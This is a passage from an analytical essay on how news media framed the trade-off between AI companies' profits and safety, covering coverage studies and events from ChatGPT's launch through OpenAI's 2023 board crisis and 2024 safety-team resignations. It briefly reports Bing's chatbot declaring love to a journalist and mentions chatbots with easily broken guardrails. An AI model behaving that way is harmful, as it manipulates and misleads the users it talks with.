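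*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found a similar emphasis on business in the United States. Its random sample was 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post*. Business and the economy was the main topic of 35% of the articles and came up in 66%. About 65% cited someone from a company, and only 29% cited a scientist.

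Benefits and risks were closer to balanced, with 53% of articles mentioning at least one benefit and 48% at least one risk. But the balance depended heavily on the topic. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Of the other 256, 45 mentioned only benefits and 74 only risks.

Chuan and colleagues also found that 61% of the articles focused on a single event or example, such as a press conference for a new product, especially in business stories. The trade-off and race claims are about how a whole industry works, so they don't fit easily into such reports. Ethics became more prominent, rising from 8% of articles in 2017 to 27% in 2018. Thirty-four articles were mainly about some kind of threat, but newspapers discussed runaway AI and threats to human existence in vaguer terms than job losses, privacy or misuse.

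Nguyen and Hekman examined 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and two technology outlets, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) cites their finding that media interest in AI nearly quadrupled from 2010 to 2015. They used software to sort the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, then checked 210 articles by hand. Some groups covered commercial topics, including one on consumer products and one on business and finance. Another group, which became prominent around 2016, covered rivalry between the United States and China, including talk of an AI "arms race". A version of the race claim, with countries as the competitors, was therefore in the press years before ChatGPT.

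These outlets became more critical over time, and the number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. About 55% of all the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyberattacks and disinformation. Biased data was the most common. Loss of control was not one of the four, so this study doesn't show how often articles mentioned it.

These studies are not fully independent, because all except the British one include *The New York Times*. The *Times* supplied 1,475 of the roughly 2,500 articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample, while the *New York Post* supplied 14. Some of the agreement between the studies may just reflect how one newspaper covered AI.

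### Who gets quoted

Even the academics in the news often had ties to industry. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues counted how often major news outlets in Britain and the United States had mentioned each country's 150 most-cited AI academics since 1980. Only 16% of these academics had an industry affiliation, but they received 65% of the mentions. They received just 18% of the academic citations, so scientific standing doesn't explain the difference.

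The researchers' interviews with British technology journalists suggest some reasons. Companies have large publicity departments, and one journalist estimated that they received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Reporters short of time go back to people who have given them good quotes before. Some also reuse quotes from press releases or other outlets, so a researcher who appears in one article is likely to appear in more.

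But the causation could also be reversed, since companies may hire academics who are already famous. Twelve of the 300 academics received 64% of the mentions, so the result depends heavily on a few careers. The count also doesn't show what these people said about AI, or whether working with a company changed it.

Vicsek and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of sources, because they recorded both whom an article quoted and whether benefits or costs predominated. Across their 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, benefits predominated in 46% and costs in 37%. The rest had no dominant framing. Both the newspaper and the people quoted made a large difference:

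| Group of articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Vicsek and colleagues write that the position of the people quoted significantly influenced the framing. That may well be true, but these figures can't establish it, because the articles differed in many other ways.

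The type of article could determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering the launch of a medical AI product will naturally interview the people who made it and describe what it is supposed to do. A columnist who objects to facial recognition may not interview anyone, and the group with no invested sources includes articles that cite nobody. In both cases, the tone might have been the same whoever the writer quoted.

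*Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* found that coverage of AI for screening and diagnosis was far more positive than coverage of AI in general. If stories on such topics also rely more on developers as sources, sourcing and tone would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

A story's tone could also determine its sources. A company may give interviews for a friendly story and refuse to comment on a hostile one. A reporter who already thinks a product is harmful may look for people who agree.

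Differences between the newspapers probably explain some of the gap, but they can't explain all of it. If tone depended only on the newspaper, then any mixture of articles from these three should be between 29% and 58% positive, apart from chance variation. The 71% and 12% figures are both well outside that range. (Politics may explain some of the differences between newspapers. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do with political ideology* (2023) describes a study of more than 7,500 articles from liberal- and conservative-leaning outlets.)

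Journalists sometimes wrote negative articles even when they quoted only invested sources. Among articles that quoted only these sources, 38% of those in *The New York Times* emphasized costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues read the negative articles closely and found that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves.

A better test would compare articles about the same product, in the same newspaper, that differ in whom they quote. An editor could go further and require an outside source for a randomly chosen half of product stories. Without such tests, it's reasonable to think that sources have some effect on tone, but the difference between 71% and 12% isn't an estimate of how large that effect is.

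The choice of sources also affects which claims reach readers. Company and business people appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, former company employees in 32, and activists in only 8. Former employees and activists are probably among the people most likely to accuse a company of putting money before safety. Articles that quoted either group were mostly negative, as were those that quoted politicians and government officials.

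### Costs meant clumsy and biased systems

The most common complaint about AI in 2021 and 2022 was that it didn't work very well. Over half of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues sampled mentioned its shortcomings, and one in *The New York Times* called current systems "clunky and erratic at times". A similar share, 57%, described AI as fast, capable or working well. Some did both because they covered one system that worked and another that didn't.

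After shortcomings, the most common concerns were about power, regulation and oversight (27%), bias and inequality (25%), and surveillance or privacy (20%). About a tenth of articles mentioned crime, war or security. Only 5 of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, which had been a prominent fear in the 2010s.

Few articles discussed loss of control. The closest category, "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", applied to 9% of articles, or about 19, but it also covered other unforeseen problems, so the actual number may be lower. A few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Almost none used the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and those that did tended to criticize them as unrealistic.

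The share of articles with mainly cost framing, 37%, is a poor measure of how often the newspapers covered AI safety as Armstrong and colleagues or OpenAI's founders understood it. Cost framing included complaints that AI was less capable than its makers had promised, which are almost the opposite of warnings that it could become too powerful to control.

It is harder to tell how often the newspapers made the trade-off claim, because the study had no category for what safety costs a developer. Some articles that made the claim may be among those on power, regulation and oversight, or on ethics. The newspapers did cover conflicts between companies and their internal critics. Vicsek and colleagues give the example of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired from its ethical AI team after disputes about the company's use of the technology. But those disputes were mainly about existing systems and the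 people they affect. If newspaper readers in early 2022 thought about companies neglecting the harms of AI, they probably thought of bias or surveillance sooner than catastrophe.

### Hype or disappointment?

Many researchers and commentators believe that the press helped companies hype AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarizes the research as finding that coverage was industry-led and generally positive, even uncritical. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argue in *What to expect when you’re expecting robots* (2022) that news outlets amplify expectations through the sources they choose and the comparisons they offer. *How our view of AI is skewed by industry hype*, a commentary on their 2018 study, extends the argument to what the public believes, but the study measured only what outlets publish.

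Vicsek and colleagues found a different pattern. Most articles in their sample contained neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was considerably more common than hype. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two from someone invested in the product, whereas disappointment could be the subject of a headline or run through a whole article. For example, *The New York Times* looked back at IBM's Watson system, which had once inspired grand promises, as a lesson in technological hubris.

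Even *The Wall Street Journal*, the most positive of the three newspapers, published articles attacking AI hype. A few articles across the sample pointed out that hype helps attract capital. In *The Washington Post*, Gebru and Mitchell wrote in June 2022 that corporations "benefit from misleading the public" about what their AI products are. This is close to the marketing claim, but Gebru and Mitchell were criticizing exaggerated claims of intelligence, not companies' warnings about danger.

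The British and American findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's figures are about topics and sources, while Vicsek and colleagues looked for a particular kind of language. An article about AI running shoes can follow a company's agenda without calling the shoes revolutionary.

The studies also differed in timing. AI coverage in the three American newspapers peaked in 2019 and then declined, so the British study came out near the peak, while the American one covers a lull. Hype as Vicsek and colleagues define it requires rising media attention, so a lull can hardly qualify, regardless of the articles' content. They acknowledge that this part of their verdict depends on the period used for comparison, since coverage was still much higher in 2021–22 than in the early 2010s.

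The newspaper articles often expressed disappointment with what AI could do so far but still predicted that it would improve. About 90% focused on the present, but 41% also compared it with the future, and the great majority of those comparisons were optimistic. Articles that quoted only sources with a stake in AI were almost four times as likely to predict improvement as those that quoted only sources without one.

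One year of coverage in three newspapers is enough to refute the claim that the press always hypes AI, but it doesn't show whether the press hyped AI in 2017, or whether television, tabloids and trade magazines were equally restrained in 2021. Vicsek and colleagues cite other research that found declining attention and a more critical tone around that time. Researchers could find out more by applying the same codebook to the 2016–2019 boom and to a wider range of outlets.

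Restrained coverage can also be wrong. Some of the articles told readers to expect small, subtle and gradual changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the sample ended. *An Alien in the Newsroom* reports that ten European and American newspapers ran about five times as many AI headlines in the six months after the release as in the six months before.

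## Product launches, warnings and resignations, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, without telling some of its directors. Helen Toner, who sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, learned about it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) coverage of her testimony in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*).

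Competition probably influenced the timing of ChatGPT's launch. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* cites a report in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI launched the chatbot largely because it feared Anthropic was about to release one of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

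If both accounts are right, this is some of the best early evidence for the race claim. One developer delayed its release, and another went ahead partly because it didn't expect the first to keep waiting. The episode also supports the main objection to founding Anthropic, since a cautious newcomer apparently made an existing company hurry even though the newcomer hadn't released its own product. But Anthropic remained a competitor despite the delay, so the episode doesn't show that a developer has to match its rivals' pace to survive.

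### "The race starts today"

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, announced a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology. "The race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters, according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. He added that the company was "going to move and move fast". A post on an AI safety forum, *OpenAI/Microsoft announce “next generation language model” integrated into Bing/Edge*, quoted this as evidence that Microsoft was deliberately racing Google, and called it "kind of bad".

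Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* that Google had been on "code red" since ChatGPT appeared. "I want people to know that we made them dance," Nadella said of Google that week. Yet O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’* that Nadella had also talked at the launch about the importance of AI reflecting human preferences and societal norms.

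Microsoft's executives were more specific with investors the same day, saying in the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. The chief financial officer, Amy Hood, spent one short paragraph on responsible AI before moving on to "the business opportunity". The five analysts in the published transcript asked about costs, advertisers, competitors and sources of revenue, and none asked about safety.

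The prize in this race was quite different from the one in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Microsoft was after advertising money, which companies can share, and coming second would still have been profitable. Hood described a small market share as an advantage because it lets a company experiment more freely. This somewhat supports the idea that challengers take more risks, though she was referring to commercial risk.

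Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company would test Bard to make sure its answers were safe and accurate. On February 8, as Google presented its search plans in Paris, Reuters pointed out that Bard had made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional clip. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

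The fall does not clearly support the safety-pays claim, because investors may simply have concluded that Google was behind, rather than punishing it for carelessness. Microsoft's launch was also hardly more careful. Within ten days, Bing's chatbot had declared its love for Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges each. The haste embarrassed Microsoft somewhat and made its product temporarily worse, but these were fairly small setbacks compared with $2 billion per point of market share.

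### The pause letter and its critics

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly.

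These conditions directly answered the race claim, because they meant no lab would have to stop alone. The proposal was also narrower than its reputation suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the proposal would not stop AI research in general or remove existing products from the market.

Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories, and the total eventually reached 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that a few early names were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute then began verifying new signatures.

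Executives from the major AI companies didn't sign the call for a pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), and no major lab paused. Musk was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT. That would fit someone who would stop only if everyone did, but also someone who was behind and wanted time to catch up.

The letter's critics introduced the word "profit", which doesn't appear in the letter itself. The first work the letter cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Four of the researchers who wrote it objected to how the signatories had used it. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, but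 thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the signatories had also ignored exploited workers, the taking of data without permission and the growing power of a few companies.

Gebru and colleagues also rejected the idea that the only choice was how fast to develop AI, and described the race as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". If developers are trapped in a race, they need an agreement to stop competing, but if they are making ordinary business decisions, regulators can require them to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

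Their dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary has held up poorly, as AI systems have since matched or beaten people at many tasks. Their argument about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a company can cause harm with either a weak system or a strong one.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also made a version of the marketing claim about the nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor. Funding is a reason to look more closely at the institute's arguments, but many signatories had no connection to Musk's money.

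This dispute was partly about what "safety" covers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, argues that the company discussed ethics in terms of safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), and that this helped it win support from technical teams, investors and partners. Someone who follows the conflict between profit and safety in those terms could easily miss most of the harms that Gebru and colleagues listed.

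### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of the leading labs. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, who had recently left Google to speak more freely. Microsoft executives also signed, but no Meta leaders did.

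The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says the sentence was kept short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show worried experts that others shared their concern. Its brevity also made it easy to sign, since signers did not have to delay a product, accept an inspection or support a particular law.

In its coverage of the statement, the *Los Angeles Times* quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for an executive like Altman. It also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected the campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. According to this account, Facebook had once asked for rules and thereby gained a say when lawmakers wrote them.

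The executives' behavior fits this theory and the race claim equally well. They signed the warning that required nothing of them, but not the one that called for a pause. A leader who sincerely worries about extinction but believes a pause would only give someone else the lead would make the same two choices.

Timing gives a little evidence against the stronger version of the marketing claim. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, after ChatGPT had become a hit and four months before the extinction statement, so investors evidently didn't need the statement. Earlier warnings could have influenced them, however, and the theory about regulation concerns a benefit that would only have come later. That theory also doesn't easily explain why professors with nothing to sell signed.

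Critics of the statement had commercial interests too. LeCun, one of the best-known researchers who said others exaggerated the danger, worked for Meta. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) describes the critics' worry as regulatory capture, in which the largest companies help write rules that protect them from competitors. Meta had recently begun sharing its models' weights with researchers, so strict rules on who could have powerful models might have hurt it more than OpenAI.

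Executives may also use talk of risk to sell their products in less dramatic ways. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analyzed 14 texts by AI executives and found that the executives often acknowledged a risk and then proposed more technology as the solution. The sample is small, however, and Pérez-Urbina also found that the executives' attitudes varied widely and had diverged further since ChatGPT's release.

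### Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples and didn't mention any dispute about safety or money, although the directors stressed that OpenAI existed to serve its mission.

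Journalists soon offered a fuller story. That night Kara Swisher cited sources who said that the company's "profit direction" and speed under Altman had been at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution (Gruber, 2023). On Saturday, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) said that the full story was unknown but that the root of the conflict appeared to be Altman's drive to popularize and commercialize AI quickly.

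By Monday this was appearing in headlines, including Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* (2023) and Reuters' *Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI reflects schism over future of AI development*. A Deccan Herald article described a "conflict between fast growth and AI safety" and also reported that Sutskever resented his diminished role in the company.

Journalists had some reason to see Altman's removal as a conflict between profit and safety. According to Platformer, Sutskever told staff on Saturday that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AI that benefits all of humanity. Altman had reportedly objected to an academic paper by Toner that he considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. OpenAI's structure, with a nonprofit board overseeing a fast-growing business, also seemed to fit the story.

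But people at OpenAI denied it from the first weekend. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision to fire Sam Altman had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". In the memo, published in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), he blamed a breakdown in communication. Lightcap wanted to calm employees and partners, so his word alone is weak evidence.

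The denial from Emmett Shear, the board's newly hired interim chief executive, is more persuasive. Shear had publicly argued for slowing AI development from "a speed of 10" to 1 or 2, so he would have had little reason to hide a safety motive he agreed with. In a post reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), he wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

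A committee of the new board then commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the previous board had accurately described its reasons and had fired Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary defended the board's right to fire Altman but also found that it hadn't needed to.

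Later testimony mostly supports this account but complicates the part about safety. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed writing a memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner also testified that the board acted on a pattern of behavior involving honesty and candor, not on any single event.

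Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that the release of GPT-4 in India had been another warning sign for the board. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could believe Altman, just as the stakes for safety were about to get much higher (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

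These accounts can all be true. Directors who meet only occasionally depend on the chief executive to tell them whether a model has passed its safety review. If they stop believing the chief executive, they can't do their job, even if they don't object to the model or to selling it. So the popular reading, that the board fired Altman for making money too fast, was probably wrong about the immediate cause but closer to right about why his honesty mattered so much to the board.

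The evidence has weaknesses. Musk owned a competing AI company, Murati had started another, and Zilis worked for one of Musk's companies and was the mother of four of his children. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from the company and control it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits.

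Altman's return is better evidence of the power of money than his firing. Microsoft offered him a job, and within three days more than 700 employees, over 95% of the staff, had threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. The board gave in, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The directors had the formal power to put the mission before any investor, but an investor with enough money could have rehired most of the company.

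Employees signed for different reasons, and not every signature was a vote for profit over safety. Many employees liked Altman, and many were about to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $90 billion. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to get even less attention.

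Many commentators nevertheless drew a lesson about the speed of AI development. *Columbia Journalism Review* concluded that supporters of faster AI research seemed to have won, and quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the crisis "came from trying to slow down AI". Shear had denied a very similar claim ten days earlier.

### The departures of 2024

Six months later, employees made the accusation that the board hadn't made. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to keep human control over AI systems much smarter than people. On May 17, Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat ...". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power).

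This was a first-hand version of the trade-off claim, and part of it could be checked. When OpenAI created the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing that share. A broken promise about a scarce resource is stronger evidence than a complaint about culture, but it doesn't show where the computing power went. It could have gone to ChatGPT's customers or to research on the next model.

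Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the Superalignment team and, within weeks, announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Later that year it also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research while she was there, and that she left because she saw no other job at the company where she could do the same work.

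Also in May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, even though he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

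On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures such as OpenAI's were not enough to change this.

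They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline in March, but a hotline run by the company doesn't give employees a right to speak to outsiders.

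Former insiders were harder to dismiss than executives or outside critics because they had seen how their employers made decisions and understood the technology. The claim that such warnings are marketing also fits them poorly. Someone who gives up shares to criticize a company is unlikely to be advertising it, and Leike's post did not help OpenAI's reputation.

Those who left OpenAI also had some interests of their own. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after resigning. In June, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founders promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Within three months it had raised $1 billion without a product. Competitors could now use criticism of OpenAI's priorities to recruit staff and attract investors. This somewhat supports the claim that safety pays, though the investors were probably also betting on Sutskever's scientific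 record.

Selection is a bigger problem, because people who think a company is neglecting safety are more likely to leave and to talk about it. Fortune (2024) pointed out that dozens of people at OpenAI were still working on safety, and that nobody outside knew whether they agreed with those who had left or felt free to say so. The departures also showed little about whether other companies were better. Campbell conceded under questioning at the trial that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company.

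Confidentiality limited the evidence further. The "right to warn" signatories described incentives and missing protections, but they didn't identify any product that OpenAI had released despite a known danger. Insiders could testify to what managers promised, which teams lost resources and who overruled whom. Their experience gave them much less of an advantage in judging how likely a catastrophe was, because that depended on systems nobody had built yet.

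## Press and trade coverage after ChatGPT

ChatGPT made AI an everyday subject for popular news websites. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose about sixfold, from 132 articles to 842. These figures don't support the tenfold rise given in the study's abstract. Even sixfold could be a bit too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages.

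### More warnings

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Articles mostly discussed AI in terms of progress and the economy, usually with approval, and gave ethics much less space.

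Ryazanov and colleagues measured what changed using semantic frames, the types of situation that words bring to mind. For example, "warn" brings to mind a person giving a warning and the subject of that warning. These frames are different from the ones Entman described. Software found about 420,000 instances of semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers then picked out 19 frames related to danger, crime, weapons or deception.

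These danger frames grew from 1.76% of all frames before the launch to 2.19% after it, and the share for warnings tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger frame also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. The second comparison is less reliable because the later articles mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8) and so had more chances to include a danger frame.

The software couldn't distinguish AI as the danger from AI as the protection. A sentence about AI catching fraudsters could count as one about danger, and so could a company's assurance that its chatbot was safe, because "safe" triggers one of the danger frames. Two people therefore read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

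Much of this increase came from specific misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger sentences that described vague threats also roughly doubled, to about 30%. The share of AI articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9%, but the number rose from 15 to 100 because there was so much more coverage. A person who read the news in general would therefore have come across AGI far more often.

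The study compares the two halves of the year as wholes, so it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of famous people's warnings about AI. The second half also included the pause letter of March 2023 and, in its last two days, the one-sentence statement on extinction. Words for leaders, such as "CEO", became considerably more common in that half, as did words that introduce what somebody said. This suggests that executives and politicians were more prominent in the coverage, although the researchers didn't record who was speaking.

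### Which dangers, and where

Later studies compared countries. Sanguinetti's *The coverage of AI in the news media* (2025) reviewed 55 studies, including a comparison of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025). They found that negative sentiment, tied to regulation, ethics and jobs, dominated in newspapers of the global North. Newspapers in the global South were more positive and more often presented AI as an innovation that could solve problems in areas like health. They attribute the difference to journalistic cultures. A newer study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles in 12 newspapers also found distinct patterns in North and South (Freie Universität Berlin, 2026).

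In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked at what people worry about more directly than measures of overall tone do. They used online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the articles that described effects of AI and summarized every harm in them, which yielded 36,793 harm summaries from 12,385 articles. It then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. Its choices closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

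The table shows how many of the articles that reported any harm included each of three kinds. One article can count in several columns.

| Outlets | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
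| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |
| US, left-leaning only | 36.7% | 36.2% | 24.9% |
| US, right-leaning only | 25.7% | 43.1% | 36.1% |

Right-leaning American outlets wrote a lot about discrimination, by which they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They complained, for example, that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia skewed its answers to the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about algorithms that turned down mortgage applicants of color. In right-leaning outlets, "malicious use" could mean a government making AI "woke", while in left-leaning outlets it could mean extremists spreading conspiracy theories.

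The category closest to AI safety, which covers system failures and dangerous capabilities, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares. Within this category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems with easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets focused more on extinction and loss of control.

The study doesn't show how often the press made the race claim. The MIT classification groups competition between AI developers with inequality and environmental damage in its socioeconomic category, and Allaham and colleagues report only the total for that category. Their sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, and strongly right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

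### The morals of AI stories

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked what lesson each story conveyed. They used 12,924 articles from twelve English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, covering January 2022 to September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000, split equally between the regions, were a comparison group of articles that matched the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but were mainly about something else.

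The researchers had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each summarize the moral of every article in one sentence, reduce that sentence to at most three keywords, and rate the article as positive, neutral or negative. They varied the wording of the instructions. They counted a moral as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of 13, which included "risk", "safety", "ethics", "accountability" and "trust".

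The keywords most distinctive of North American stories included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", while "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more typical of stories from the other regions. The "greed" result is the closest any of these studies comes to detecting the profit-versus-safety story, but it shows only that the word was more typical of North America than of other regions, not that it was common. The word could just as easily have referred to a swindler as to an AI company.

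Of the North American AI stories, 33.1% were negative, compared with 12.8–14.7% in the other three regions. However, an even larger share of the North American comparison articles was negative: 40.8%, compared with 14.9–24.5% elsewhere. Piper and Pearman conclude that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

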